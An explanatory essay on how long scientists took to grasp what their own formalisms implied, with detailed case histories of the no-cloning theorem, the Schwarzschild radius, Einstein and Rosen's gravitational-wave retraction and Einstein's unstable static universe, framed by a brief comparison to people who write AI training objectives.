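# How long communities take to understand the formalisms they build

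## Why writing an equation down does not reveal what it implies

Scientists and mathematicians have often written down an equation or a set of axioms and then needed years, sometimes decades, to find out what it implies. Often the people who wrote it got the consequences wrong too. Engineers who write targets and rules for machines are in a similar position, and in machine learning the targets are equations.

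A *formalism* is a set of equations, axioms or formal rules from which people can derive conclusions, such as Newton's laws of motion or the rules of arithmetic. An *implication* is a statement that follows from a formalism, whether or not anyone has derived it. An *interpretation* is an account of what the symbols in a formalism stand for in the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), a logician may let p stand for "there is a hen in the yard" or for some other sentence, and the rules for combining p with other letters stay the same. A person can therefore derive a conclusion correctly and still misunderstand what it is about.

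In engineering, a *training objective* is the quantity that a training procedure is meant to increase or decrease. For a language model, this is commonly the probability it assigns to the word that actually comes next in a text. A *specification* is a written statement of how a system must behave. A training objective is a formula, so it strictly implies that some behaviours score higher than others, whatever its author had in mind. Many specifications are written in ordinary language, so their implications are less exact.

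### Knowing the axioms without the consequences

A person who accepts a set of axioms is committed to everything that follows from them, but may not know what all those consequences are. One obstacle is that proofs can be very long. Fermat's Last Theorem is a statement about whole numbers that a schoolchild can read, but mathematicians took about 350 years to prove it, and Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof fills more than a hundred pages.

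There is also no mechanical procedure that can always correctly determine whether a statement follows from a set of axioms when both are written in the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed this independently in 1936. A machine can list every valid derivation one after another, so any statement that does follow will eventually appear. If the statement does not follow, the machine may search for ever, and there is no general way to tell that the search will never succeed.

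The difficulty appears even in simple arithmetic. Someone quick at arithmetic can work out 53 × 47 by subtracting 9 from 2,500. Far fewer people can find the prime factors of 2,491, although the equation 53 × 47 = 2,491 answers both questions.

Idealised models of knowledge leave out the difficulty of working out what a statement implies. In epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible situation compatible with their information. If B follows logically from A, then B is true in every situation where A is true, so anyone who knows A automatically knows B. The person in the model therefore knows every logical consequence of what they know, which philosophers call the problem of *logical omniscience*. Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book laid the foundation for the approach, recognised that real people are different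 and wrote that "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". One later fix, awareness logic, separates implicit knowledge, which includes all the consequences, from explicit knowledge, which includes only those the person is also aware of. In these terms, the author of a formalism implicitly knows all its implications from the first day but may never know some of them explicitly.

### Three kinds of delay and four dates

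The *delay* of an implication is the time between the statement of a formalism and general acceptance of that implication. A delay can occur because nobody derives the result, or because somebody derives it but misreads it, as Einstein did when he took the Schwarzschild radius for a physical limit. It can also occur because colleagues refuse to believe a result that somebody has derived and read correctly. A faster way of deriving results helps only in the first case.

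To compare cases, we need four dates: when someone stated the formalism, when existing tools first made the implication derivable, when someone derived it, and when the field accepted it. The date when it became derivable is the hardest to fix because it depends on judging what a competent person of the time could have done. We need that date because if the mathematics for a proof appeared only forty years after the equation, those forty years are not evidence of poor intuition.

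### The no-cloning theorem

The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics holds that no device can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Proving it requires very little of the theory's mathematics, which was available almost from the start. Erwin Schrödinger published his equation in 1926, and John von Neumann's 1932 book gave the theory a mathematical form that physicists still use.

A quantum state is a vector, an arrow of length 1 in an abstract space. The inner product of two states a and b, written ⟨a,b⟩, measures their overlap. It is 1 if the states are the same and 0 if they are at right angles, when a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. For pairs of systems, the inner products multiply. Every change in an isolated quantum system is linear, which means that it acts on each part of a sum of states and adds the results. It also preserves lengths. Any operation with both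 properties preserves inner products, because the lengths of sums such as a + b determine the inner product of a and b.

Now suppose that one such operation copies both a and b. It takes a system in state a together with a blank system and leaves both in state a, and it does the same for b. The overlap between the two cases is then:

- before copying: ⟨a,b⟩ × ⟨blank,blank⟩ = ⟨a,b⟩
- after copying: ⟨a,b⟩ × ⟨a,b⟩ = ⟨a,b⟩²

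The operation cannot change the overlap ⟨a,b⟩, but copying both states would square it, so ⟨a,b⟩ must be 0 or 1. The device can therefore copy two different states only if they are at right angles. The same limit applies if the copier has internal parts that finish in different states. The overlap of those final states has a size of at most 1, so the size of ⟨a,b⟩ would have to be no larger than its own square, which is impossible for a number strictly between 0 and 1.

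Wootters and Zurek (2025) present this argument in *The no-cloning theorem* alongside one that uses only linearity, which they first used to prove the result in *A single quantum cannot be cloned* (1982). A photon's polarisation can be vertical (V) or horizontal (H), and a diagonal photon is the sum (V + H)/√2. By linearity, a device that copies V and H correctly must turn the diagonal photon into (VV + HH)/√2. Two genuine diagonal photons would be (VV + VH + HV + HH)/2. The difference is observable because testing both photons for V or H gives one of each half the time for two genuine copies, but never for the device's output.

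None of this forbids ordinary copying. A computer can duplicate a file because the states that encode 0 and 1 are at right angles. Scarani, Iblisdir and colleagues point out in *Quantum cloning* that cells can duplicate DNA because the information lies in which molecules are present, not in their quantum states.

### How physicists came to prove it

Dennis Dieks published his own version of the no-cloning theorem in the same year as Wootters and Zurek, and the journals received the two papers six days apart (Ortigoso, 2017, *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem*). Both papers were replies to a faulty proposal for signalling faster than light.

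Its author was Nick Herbert, a physicist in California with no academic affiliation, who called the scheme FLASH. A source emits pairs of entangled photons. The sender measures one photon of each pair for either plane polarisation (V or H) or circular polarisation (left or right), and its partner takes on a definite polarisation of the same kind. The partner flies to the receiver, where a laser tube turns it into a burst of 4N identical photons, N for each of four detectors tuned to V, H, left and right. If the partner is vertical, the detectors count N, 0, N/2 and N/2. If it is circular, one of the two circular detectors counts zero instead. The receiver sees which detector counted zero and knows at once which kind of polarisation the sender chose to measure.

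*Foundations of Physics* sent Herbert's paper to two referees in 1981. Asher Peres recommended publication. In *How the No-Cloning Theorem Got its Name*, he recalls being sure that the paper was wrong and expecting that the search for the error would lead to progress. GianCarlo Ghirardi recommended rejection. In *Entanglement, Nonlocality, Superluminal Signaling and Cloning* (2013), he recalls hearing that two other physicists, Gozzini and Peierls, were trying to refute Herbert by appealing to the noise in real lasers. Ghirardi was convinced that the obstacle lay in the general theory, and after some days he found that a tube that copies V and H cannot also copy the circular polarisations if it operates linearly. He put this argument in his report but did not take it further, which he later called a mistake. Peres describes the report as a special case of the 1982 theorem. Ghirardi objects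 that his argument is the same and equally general, and it does use the same step from linearity as Wootters and Zurek's.

A proof was already in print by then, in the first issue of the very journal that took Herbert's paper. Park (1970), in *The Concept of Transition in Quantum Mechanics*, wanted to know whether a measurement must disturb the thing measured. One way round the disturbance would be to copy the system's state onto a second system and measure that. Park wrote the unknown state as aα + bβ, where α and β are states at right angles and a and b are numbers, and assumed an operation T that copies it for every a and b. Taking the inner product with the state αα gives

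a·p + b·q = a²

where p and q are fixed numbers that depend only on T. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives p = 1. Setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives q = 0. Setting both to 1/√2 then gives 1/√2 = 1/2, which is absurd. The inner-product argument yields the same absurdity for two states whose overlap is 1/√2.

Park concluded that one kind of measurement was impossible and then looked for kinds that were possible. His abstract does not mention copying. Ortigoso found 11 papers that cite Park's, none of them for its proof. One of the 11 is the 1993 paper on quantum teleportation, whose authors include both Wootters and Peres. One sentence in it cites Park for an example of swapping two states, and Wootters and Zurek for the impossibility of duplicating them.

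Park's result does not fit neatly into any of the three kinds of delay. He derived it and read it correctly, and nobody rejected it, but nobody noticed it, and Park does not seem to have thought it important. For the field as a whole, the effect was the same as if no one had derived it. The four dates are 1926 to 1932 for the formalism, 1932 at the latest for derivability, 1970 for the first derivation, and the years just after 1982 for acceptance. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard were relying on the theorem for quantum cryptography in 1984. The Nature paper had only 29 citations after ten years, but that reflects a lack of interest in the result more than doubt about it.

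### Why it took fifty years

Von Neumann's own model of measurement contained the decisive step, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. In that model, an apparatus that correctly records each of several orthogonal states turns a superposition of them into a superposition of records, just as the photon copier turns V + H into VV + HH.

Peres suggests that "these things were well known to those who know things well", and there is some truth in that. Around 1970 Stephen Wiesner designed banknotes that no forger could duplicate, because each contained quantum states unknown to the holder. He reasoned that anyone who could copy a state once could copy it many times and then determine what it was, which quantum mechanics forbids. A journal rejected his paper, and it appeared only in 1983. But if it had been common knowledge that an unknown quantum state cannot be copied, Gozzini and Peierls would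 probably not have looked for laser noise, and Ghirardi would not have needed days to find the answer.

Others came close to finding the limits on quantum copying. In 1957 Charles Townes and two colleagues wrote down equations for amplification in the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor. Those equations directly imply the maximum accuracy of an imperfect quantum copier. In 1961 Eugene Wigner asked whether a living organism, treated as a quantum state, could reproduce. He calculated that reproduction would have to satisfy N²R equations with only N + R + NR unknowns, where N is the dimension of the space describing the organism and R is the dimension of the space describing the leftovers of its food. If both are 100, that is a million equations in 10,200 unknowns, and Wigner thought a solution would be a miracle. He missed the simpler and stronger fact that no physical process can copy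 every quantum state.

Scarani and colleagues see no obvious reason for the delay, though they remark that nobody in Townes's time looked at physics in terms of information. The timing supports that remark. Hardly anybody had asked about copying for most of the half-century before Herbert's paper raised the question. One referee then answered it in days, and two independent proofs were in print by the end of the following year.

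Proving the theorem did not settle what quantum mechanics implies about copying either. The theorem rules out only perfect copies, so it does not fully explain why FLASH fails, though physicists have often cited it as the reason. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery found an operation that copies any state of a two-state system with a fidelity of 5/6. According to *Experimental test of the no signaling theorem* (2007), the best achievable copies are good enough that noise alone cannot account for the failure. The scheme fails because linearity applies to the whole mixture of states the receiver might get. A receiver who does not know the sender's result faces either an even mixture of V and H or an even mixture of left and right. Quantum mechanics describes both mixtures identically, so any process it allows, however well it copies, produces the same statistics for both.

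More than forty years after the no-cloning theorem, Yamaguchi and Kempf (2025), in *Encrypted Qubits can be Cloned*, proved a further implication: one can make any number of perfect copies of a qubit (a two-state quantum system) provided that the copies are encrypted. Their method starts with n entangled pairs and lets the original interact with one member of each pair, after which each of those members looks like noise on its own. Any one of them can be combined with all the untouched partners, which serve as the key, to recover the original state exactly. Recovery uses up the key, so a second readable copy never exists and the theorem still holds. *Experimental demonstration that qubits can be cloned at will* (2026) implemented the scheme on IBM processors with up to 154 qubits, and argues that physicists need to refine their understanding of the theorem. The 2025 proof is about a page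 long and uses operators that Wolfgang Pauli introduced in the 1920s.

The physicists who missed these implications were experts who used a compact formalism every day. People who build AI systems also write down formulas and rules, often with far less time to study them, and users of some training objectives have already misread what those objectives reward. If physicists can misjudge their own equations for decades, a designer's intuition about an objective or a specification may also be unreliable.

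## Notation mistaken for physics: the Schwarzschild radius and gravitational waves

Hardly anyone before the 1980s had asked whether a device could copy an unknown quantum state, but physicists had Schwarzschild's formula from 1916, and some of the best of them studied it closely. Even so, for about forty years most physicists mistook a fault in the formula's coordinates at the Schwarzschild radius for a physical feature.

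The formula belongs to general relativity, the theory Albert Einstein completed in November 1915, which treats gravity as the curvature of spacetime (space and time taken together). Its basic object is the *metric*, a rule that gives the distance or the elapsed time between neighbouring events. To write a metric down, a physicist first labels every event with four numbers, called coordinates. These labels are arbitrary, like the lines of longitude on a globe, which all meet at the poles even though the ground there is like the ground anywhere else. A *coordinate singularity* is a place where a formula gives an infinite value because of the coordinates chosen, although the geometry there is regular.

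### What happens at the Schwarzschild radius

Karl Schwarzschild, a German astronomer serving on the eastern front, found his exact solution of Einstein's equations in hospital, a few months before he died in May 1916. It describes the empty space around a spherical mass M. Johannes Droste, a Dutch student, independently found the form that physicists now use in the same year:

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r) c²dt² + dr²/(1 − r_s/r) + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²), where r_s = 2GM/c²

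Here t is the time on a distant observer's clock, θ and φ are angles, and r is the circumference of a circle around the mass, divided by 2π. G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. At r = r_s the bracket 1 − r_s/r is zero, so the dt² term vanishes and the dr² term, which is divided by the same bracket, becomes infinite.

For the Sun, r_s is about 3 km. The formula holds only outside matter, and the Sun's surface is 700,000 km from its centre, so the trouble never arises in the solar system. It arises only for a mass squeezed inside its own Schwarzschild radius.

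To find out whether the geometry itself fails at the Schwarzschild radius, one can calculate a quantity that does not depend on the coordinates. The usual choice is the Kretschmann scalar, which is built from the squares of the curvature's components and equals 12r_s²/r⁶ for this solution. At r = r_s it is 12/r_s⁴, which is finite and gets smaller as the mass increases, and it is infinite only at the centre, where r = 0.

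One finite number is not quite proof, since some other measure of curvature might still diverge. The proof is a set of labels in which the whole metric behaves. Eddington–Finkelstein coordinates replace t with a new time t′:

t′ = t + (r_s/c) ln|r/r_s − 1|

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r) c²dt′² + 2(r_s/r) c dt′dr + (1 + r_s/r) dr² + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)

At r = r_s the first three coefficients are 0, 2 and 2, and no term divides by zero. The zero coefficient does not make the metric degenerate, because the cross term keeps the determinant of the time and radial part at −1 for every r (in units where c = 1). The logarithm is infinite at r_s and cancels the infinity already in t.

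A falling body makes the point more directly. Zenginoğlu (2025), in *Bridging time across null horizons*, sets out a third version, in which the time T is what a clock reads if it has fallen from rest at a great distance:

ds² = −(1 − r_s/r) c²dT² + 2√(r_s/r) c dT dr + dr² + r²(dθ² + sin²θ dφ²)

Such a body falls at the rate dr/dT = −c√(r_s/r). Putting that into the metric gives ds² = −c²dT², which confirms that T is the body's *proper time*, the time on its own clock. The fall from r_s to the centre then takes

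(1/c) ∫ √(r/r_s) dr, from 0 to r_s, = 2r_s/3c

For a mass equal to the Sun's, that is about 7 microseconds. In the old time t, the same body never reaches r_s. A light ray close to the radius takes another 23 microseconds of t for each tenfold reduction in the remaining distance, and it would need infinitely many such reductions to arrive.

The radius r_s does mark a physical boundary. Light sent outwards from r_s stays there, and light sent outwards from any point further in still moves inwards, so nothing inside can get out. Physicists now call this boundary an event horizon. But as Baumgarte explains in *Black Holes*, an observer falling through it would not necessarily notice anything special.

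### The misreading, from 1916 to 1960

Schwarzschild's own choice of radial coordinate started the confusion. Fromholz, Poisson and Will (2013), in *The Schwarzschild metric*, reconstruct how he chose it. The Einstein papers he had read required coordinates in which the determinant of the metric is −1, a restriction Einstein dropped a few months later. To satisfy this requirement, Schwarzschild used a radial coordinate ρ, related to the modern r by r = (ρ³ + b)^(1/3), where b was a constant still to be fixed. He wanted the metric to be regular everywhere except at the mass, which he placed at ρ = 0, and this gave b = r_s³. His "point" at ρ = 0 is therefore the whole sphere r = r_s, which has area 4πr_s² by his own formula.

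Some authors still argue from Schwarzschild's original paper that black holes cannot exist and that the idea of them came from a mistake by the mathematician David Hilbert. Corda (2018), in *A clarification on the debate on "the original Schwarzschild solution"*, answers them by showing that Schwarzschild's original solution and the standard one differ only in their coordinates.

Hilbert declared the metric singular at r_s in December 1916. Max von Laue repeated this in his 1921 textbook and added that no other coordinates could remove the singularity, which "lies entirely in the nature of things". In the same year, according to Zenginoğlu, Allvar Gullstrand and Paul Painlevé each found the version of the metric with the falling clock, which is regular at r_s. Neither recognised it as Schwarzschild's solution in other coordinates. Gullstrand sat on the Nobel committee, and Zenginoğlu says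 Einstein never received the prize for relativity because Gullstrand misunderstood coordinates.

On 5 April 1922, at a public discussion at the Collège de France in Paris, the mathematician Jacques Hadamard asked Einstein what would happen if a mass were so concentrated that the radius r_s lay in the empty space outside it. Einstein replied that this would be an "unimaginable misfortune" for the theory and jokingly named it the "Hadamard catastrophe". Two days later he presented a calculation by Schwarzschild for a ball of matter, in which the pressure at the centre becomes infinite before the ball is small enough to fit inside r_s. He concluded that matter could not become that concentrated, which left his interpretation of the formula unchanged.

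In 1924 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington wrote down the coordinates that now bear his name. *Necessitating Spacetime* (2023) credits him with distinguishing real singularities from those due to coordinates, yet he did not mention that his new formula had removed a coordinate singularity at r_s. He was comparing Einstein's theory of gravity with a rival theory by Alfred North Whitehead, not studying the behaviour at that radius.

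In 1933 Georges Lemaître, the Belgian priest and cosmologist, became the first person to say explicitly that the singularity was fictitious. He said it arose because Schwarzschild, Droste and the early textbook writers had required a *static* metric, in which no coefficient depends on time and no term mixes time with space. Dropping the second condition is enough to remove the infinity, as the cross terms above show.

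Einstein knew Lemaître personally, but in 1935 he and his assistant Nathan Rosen still called r_s a singularity. They objected that singularities make a theory so arbitrary that they nullify its laws. To remove this one, they introduced a new variable u, with u² = r − r_s, which makes the infinite coefficient finite. The determinant of the metric was still zero at u = 0, and the field equations involve dividing by it, so they multiplied the equations by its square. They then let u take negative as well as positive values, which gave two copies of the space outside r_s joined at a neck. They proposed this "Einstein–Rosen bridge" as a model of a particle.

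David Finkelstein rediscovered Eddington's coordinates in 1958 and understood what they describe, a "perfect unidirectional membrane" that causes can cross one way only. In 1960 Martin Kruskal and George Szekeres independently published coordinates that cover the entire spacetime. In Kruskal's version the time and radial part of the metric is

(4r_s³/r) e^(−r/r_s) (−dT² + dR²)

where T and R are new labels. The coefficient is finite for every r above zero. Kruskal noticed that the complete solution already contains the kind of bridge that Einstein and Rosen had "sought to obtain by modifying the field equations". They had altered the theory to obtain something that it implied unaltered.

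The formalism dates from 1915 and the solution from 1916. The new time coordinates need only a logarithm and some algebra, so the result could have been derived almost at once. Two people wrote down a regular form in 1921 without recognizing what it was, Lemaître drew the correct conclusion in 1933, and the field accepted it around 1960. More than half of the delay came after Lemaître had published the result and interpreted it correctly. Notation was only part of the reason. Baumgarte adds that physicists doubted whether any real object could collapse so far, and that before the 1960s astronomers had seen nothing that needed such an object to explain it.

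### Whether Einstein made a beginner's mistake

Students in introductory courses now learn not to take r_s for a singularity, and historians have struggled to explain how Einstein and Hilbert could have made that mistake. In a 1999 survey, John Earman and Jean Eisenstaedt wrote that Hilbert's failure "defies rational explanation". Norton (2024), in *Einstein Against Singularities*, argues that Einstein and Hilbert did not blunder, because they were using a different method with its own rules.

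Nineteenth-century mathematicians developed two ways of handling curved spaces. Those in the tradition of Carl Friedrich Gauss studied the surface itself and treated a formula as a description of it, which could be good in some places and bad in others. Those in the tradition of Elwin Christoffel studied the formula, along with every other formula they could turn it into by an allowed change of variables. Einstein learned his mathematics from Christoffel's tradition. He and Hilbert allowed only one-to-one changes of variables, and Hilbert wrote this restriction into his definition of a regular metric.

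Under that rule, no allowed change of coordinates can remove the singularity at r_s. In Kruskal's complete spacetime, for given angles, all the labels with r = r_s and finite t refer to the same event. Coordinates that respect the geometry must merge these labels, which a one-to-one change of coordinates cannot do. Polar coordinates on a flat sheet of paper have the same problem. The distance formula is dr² + r²dθ², and at r = 0 every value of θ refers to the same point, so Hilbert's definition, applied strictly, makes even this formula singular at the origin.

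The 1935 paper supports Norton's claim that Einstein knew what he was doing. Before turning to Schwarzschild's solution, Einstein and Rosen worked through a simpler example, in which they took the flat spacetime of special relativity, which has no gravity, and relabelled it with the coordinates of an accelerating observer. The time term becomes a constant times x²dt², which vanishes at x = 0. They had just derived this formula from flat spacetime and remarked that the new coordinates covered only part of that spacetime, so they knew where the formula came from when they called x = 0 a singularity and interpreted it as a concentration of mass.

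Einstein had also heard the geometrical objection long before, from a leading geometer. In 1917 the Dutch astronomer Willem de Sitter found a solution for a universe with no matter in it. In the solution's static form, the coefficient of the time term is cos²(r/R), where R is a constant, so it is zero at r = πR/2. Einstein announced in March 1918 that the solution had a real singularity there, and suggested that it marked a shell of matter. This fit his conviction that no spacetime could exist without matter to produce it.

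Felix Klein, Hilbert's colleague in Göttingen, described the same universe as a hyperboloid, a curved surface inside a flat spacetime of five dimensions, on which every point is like every other. Two of the five coordinates, ν and ω, determine de Sitter's time t through

ν/ω = tanh(ct/R)

Einstein's singularity lies where ν and ω are both zero. The time coordinate t depends on their ratio, which is 0/0 there, so t has no definite value, just as the angle has none at the origin of polar coordinates. Klein wrote to Einstein on 16 June 1918 that the singularity "can be simply transformed away".

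Einstein's answer, four days later, began "You are quite right". He agreed that de Sitter's world is free of singularities in itself and that one appears only in the change to the static form. But the surfaces t = t₁ and t = t₂ cross on Klein's hyperboloid and do not cross in the static form, so Einstein regarded the two as different solutions. He considered it a physical question which of them could describe the universe, and he inferred from the slow motion of the stars that the universe was static. Klein accepted this in print in December. *Einstein against black holes* (Norton 2025) presents the exchange as a contest in which Klein backed down first. That is a fair account of the physics, where Klein deferred to Einstein, but Einstein had already conceded the mathematical point. Einstein also turned out to be wrong about the physics. By the end of the 1920s astronomers had found that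 the universe is expanding, and in 1932 Einstein and de Sitter jointly gave up the static requirement.

Norton also uses an invented theory to show that the formula alone cannot determine whether the fault at r = 0 is harmless or a real singularity, because that depends on how the formula is interpreted. In this theory, dr² + r²dθ² gives the delay of signals between electric charges on the surface of a cylinder whose rim is at r = 0. The points on the rim are all distinct, yet the delay between any two of them is zero, so the singularity is part of the physics.

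The defence has limits, because Einstein did not keep to the one-to-one rule where it was inconvenient. In 1918 he exempted the origin of de Sitter's coordinates, and in 1935 he and Rosen exempted the poles of Schwarzschild's. The demand for a static metric was largely what stopped him from exempting r_s as well, and the field equations do not require a static metric. Zenginoğlu, who writes from the geometrical side, calls Hilbert's argument for regular transformations incorrect, because only a singular change of coordinates can turn a singular coordinate into a regular one.

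Even without new coordinates, the original 1916 metric implies that a falling body reaches r_s in a finite time by its own clock. Someone who refuses to continue the solution past that point cannot say what the clock reads next. Norton thinks the question did not interest Einstein, who expected the body to hit matter first.

If Norton is right, the episode is poor evidence that experts make elementary slips. Greater mathematical skill would not have helped, since Hilbert and Hermann Weyl, both first-rate mathematicians, sided with Einstein, and Einstein had known of Klein's objection since 1918. The fault lay in a convention about which operations were legitimate and in a physical assumption attached to the symbols, and checking the algebra would reveal neither. Even on Norton's account, understanding was delayed and the confidence was misplaced. Norton ascribes the modern verdict to hindsight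 and to observations such as the images from the Event Horizon Telescope. Those observations show that nature contains horizons, but the regularity of the metric at r_s is a mathematical result, which Lemaître reached in 1933 without them.

### The proof that gravitational waves do not exist

A year after the bridge paper, Einstein and Rosen ran into another coordinate singularity, and this time Einstein retracted a prediction of his own.

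Einstein had already changed his mind about gravitational waves once. In February 1916 he wrote to Schwarzschild that there were none analogous to light waves, but by June he had predicted them. He treated the metric as flat spacetime plus a small ripple and dropped every term in which the ripple is multiplied by itself, which left a wave equation like the one for light. Chen, Nester and Ni (2016), in *A brief history of gravitational wave research*, note that his 1916 paper contained a serious error, which Einstein corrected in 1918 along with his formula for the energy the waves carry.

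Einstein had found three types of wave, of which two were only changes in the coordinates and the third was real. Eddington confirmed this in 1922 by calculating the curvature instead of the metric. The two spurious types carried no energy and could travel at any speed, or, as Eddington put it, at "the speed of thought". A method for distinguishing waves in the coordinates from waves in the geometry was therefore in print fourteen years before Einstein and Rosen needed it.

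In 1936 they looked for an exact plane wave, without dropping any terms. Every attempt produced a singularity somewhere in the metric, and they concluded that no such waves could exist. A simple example shows what they were up against. Let a wave travel along x, write u for ct − x, and let F and G be functions of u alone:

ds² = −c²dt² + dx² + F²dy² + G²dz²

Einstein's equations for empty space reduce to F″/F + G″/G = 0, where double primes mark second derivatives, and the curvature depends only on these two ratios. Before a short pulse arrives, F and G are both 1 and spacetime is flat. While it passes, F″ is, say, negative and G″ is positive. Afterwards both second derivatives are zero again, so F decreases linearly until it reaches zero. At that point the dy² term vanishes and F″/F takes the form 0/0.

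Yet spacetime there is flat, because the pulse has already passed, and only the coordinates have failed. Each point with fixed x, y and z follows a freely floating particle, and the pulse nudges these particles towards one another in the y direction. When they meet, many values of y label the same place. No choice of pulse avoids this, because the field equation implies that √(FG) can only curve downwards once a wave has arrived, so it must eventually reach zero. Einstein and Rosen were right that the singularity was unavoidable in coordinates of this kind, but they mistook it for a physical one.

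Einstein wrote to his friend Max Born that gravitational waves did not exist, although the first approximation had made physicists sure of them. He took this as a sign that the full equations allow less than physicists had believed. However, the approximate calculation of 1916 was right, and Einstein had reached the wrong answer by misreading the exact one.

The paper, "Do Gravitational Waves Exist?", went to the *Physical Review* that summer. According to Kennefick's *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity*, the editor, John Tate, sent Einstein a critical report from an anonymous referee on 23 July and asked for his reaction. The referee pointed out that the difficulty disappears in cylindrical coordinates, where the solution plainly describes cylindrical waves. He also discussed why plane waves with infinitely wide fronts produce singular coefficients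 even where the field is flat.

Einstein replied on 27 July that he had sent the manuscript for publication and had not authorised Tate to show it to specialists. He saw no reason to answer the "in any case erroneous" comments and withdrew the paper. German journals had not treated him this way, and he never published in the *Physical Review* again. The *Journal of the Franklin Institute* accepted the paper with its conclusion unchanged.

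By then Rosen had left for the Soviet Union, and Einstein had a new assistant, Leopold Infeld. Weinstein (2016), in *Einstein and Gravitational Waves 1936-1938*, retells Infeld's account of the following weeks. Infeld doubted the result at first, but he came to believe it after studying the manuscript and devised his own proof. He showed the proof to Howard Percy Robertson, a Princeton relativist just back from a year in California, who was sure that gravitational waves existed. Robertson went through Infeld's two pages line by line and found a minus sign that should have been a plus.

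Robertson then explained that Einstein's argument was wrong because the singularities came from the coordinates. If one read the same metric as a cylindrical wave, the singularity would lie on the central axis, where one expects the wave's source anyway. When Infeld took this to Einstein, Einstein said he had just found a mistake himself. He was due to lecture on the subject the next day, and he ended the lecture by saying he did not know whether gravitational waves existed.

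Einstein rewrote the paper in proof, and it came out in January 1937 as "On Gravitational Waves", with an exact solution for cylindrical waves and the opposite conclusion. In a closing note, he thanks Robertson and says that he and his coauthor had "interpreted our formula results erroneously". This was accurate, since the formulas had needed little correction. Robertson wrote to Tate in February that he had convinced Einstein that the paper "proved the opposite of what he thought", and suggested that Tate compare the published version with the referee's report. Robertson's role as the referee became known only in this century. Einstein had rejected his correction in the anonymous report in July, then accepted it when Robertson made it in person.

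Others had already published the necessary results. In 1925 the Austrian physicist Guido Beck found the cylindrical waves, and Hans Brinkmann, a mathematician working on a different problem, wrote the plane-wave metric in coordinates without singularities. The 1937 paper cites neither of them, nor anyone else.

In 1938, Einstein, Infeld and Banesh Hoffmann calculated the motion of slowly moving masses and found no radiation. Weinstein also says that Einstein had gone back to denying the waves, which probably makes too much of that paper. The three expanded in powers of v/c, the speed of the masses over the speed of light, and took only the first two stages. Chen and colleagues point out that the energy loss to waves first appears at the fifth power, beyond those stages, and Kennefick says that the three did not consider radiation in that paper.

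But Rosen did not change his mind. He learned of the revision from a newspaper cutting a friend sent him. By then he had found an error of his own, but he disliked what Einstein had done with the paper, and in 1937 he published an argument against plane waves in a Soviet journal. Other physicists were still publishing similar arguments in 1955. Hermann Bondi, Felix Pirani and Ivor Robinson answered them in 1959 with a full analysis of the plane wave, and remarked that Rosen had not sufficiently distinguished coordinate singularities from physical ones.

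Rosen had meanwhile moved to a different objection. At a conference in 1955 he argued that the waves carry no energy, a question that participants at a meeting in Chapel Hill took up two years later. In his 1979 paper "Does Gravitational Radiation Exist?", he argued that a source would lose no energy to waves because the universe contains too little matter to absorb them. That same year, radio astronomers reported that two neutron stars were spiralling towards each other at about the rate the 1918 energy formula predicts, after Eddington's correction of a factor of two.

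## Prior convictions that overruled or blocked a derivation

In 1917 Einstein changed his field equations to fit his belief that the universe is static. That belief then kept him from noticing that the changed equations, like the original ones, do not allow a lasting static universe. In 1918 he accepted Klein's mathematics but still ruled out de Sitter's world, because he was sure that the universe is static.

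### The static universe

Gravity attracts, so evenly spread matter that starts at rest will fall together. In February 1917 Einstein prevented this by adding a term that acts as a repulsion throughout space, with a new constant now called the cosmological constant (Λ). He wrote that the term was "necessary only for the purpose of making possible a quasi-static distribution of matter".

His universe is closed, like the surface of a sphere with one more dimension, and R is its radius. The Russian physicist Alexander Friedmann published two equations for a changing R in 1922, which Belenkiy (2013) sets out in *The Waters I am Entering No One yet Has Crossed*. For matter of density ρ without pressure, they combine into

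R̈/R = Λ/3 − 4πGρ/3

where R̈ is the acceleration of R, and Λ has the units of one over time squared. R can stay constant only if Λ = 4πGρ, and the other equation then gives R = c/√Λ.

Now let the radius differ from its balanced value R₀ by a small fraction ε, so that R = R₀(1 + ε). The same matter fills a volume proportional to R³, so its density becomes ρ₀(1 − 3ε), and

ε̈ = Λ/3 − (Λ/3)(1 − 3ε) = Λε

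The deviation grows as e^(√Λ t). If the universe is slightly too large, its gravity weakens while the repulsion stays the same, so it expands further. If it is slightly too small, it collapses.

A deviation grows by a factor of e, about 2.7, in a time of 1/√Λ, or R₀/c. Einstein never published a value for R₀, but *Einstein's 1917 Static Model of the Universe* (O'Raifeartaigh, O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2017) cites a value of ten million light years from his letters. At that size the growth time is ten million years, and geologists had already dated some rocks to more than a billion years. Over a billion years, a deviation of one part in 10⁴³ would have become as large as the universe. By Einstein's own figures, his universe was very unlikely to have lasted as long as the Earth.

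O'Raifeartaigh and colleagues call Einstein's failure to consider stability perhaps the strangest aspect of his 1917 paper. The objection was more than two centuries old, since the theologian Richard Bentley had told Newton that a balance between the attractions of the stars would be unstable. In *Einstein's cosmic model of 1931 revisited*, O'Raifeartaigh and McCann (2013) suggest that Einstein overlooked the instability because it is easiest to see in the equations for a changing R, and he had fixed R at the start.

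When Friedmann did let R change, he found universes that expand, contract or do one after the other. Einstein replied within three months with a note calling the results "suspicious". He thought the field equations forced the density to stay constant, and the radius with it. In fact they keep ρR³ constant, so the total mass stays the same while the density falls. His mistake gave the answer he expected, which probably made it harder to notice.

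Friedmann sent Einstein the full derivation in December 1922, but Einstein was abroad. In May 1923 Friedmann's colleague Yuri Krutkov met Einstein in Leiden and took him through the letter. Krutkov then wrote to his sister that he had defeated Einstein in the argument, according to *On the perturbed Friedmann equations in Newtonian Gauge* (2024). Einstein published a retraction that blamed an error in his own calculations, but he still doubted that the new solutions described anything physical. His draft, which *The Mythical Snake which Swallows its Tail* (2013) quotes, said that "a physical significance can hardly be ascribed" to them, though he crossed this out before it went to print.

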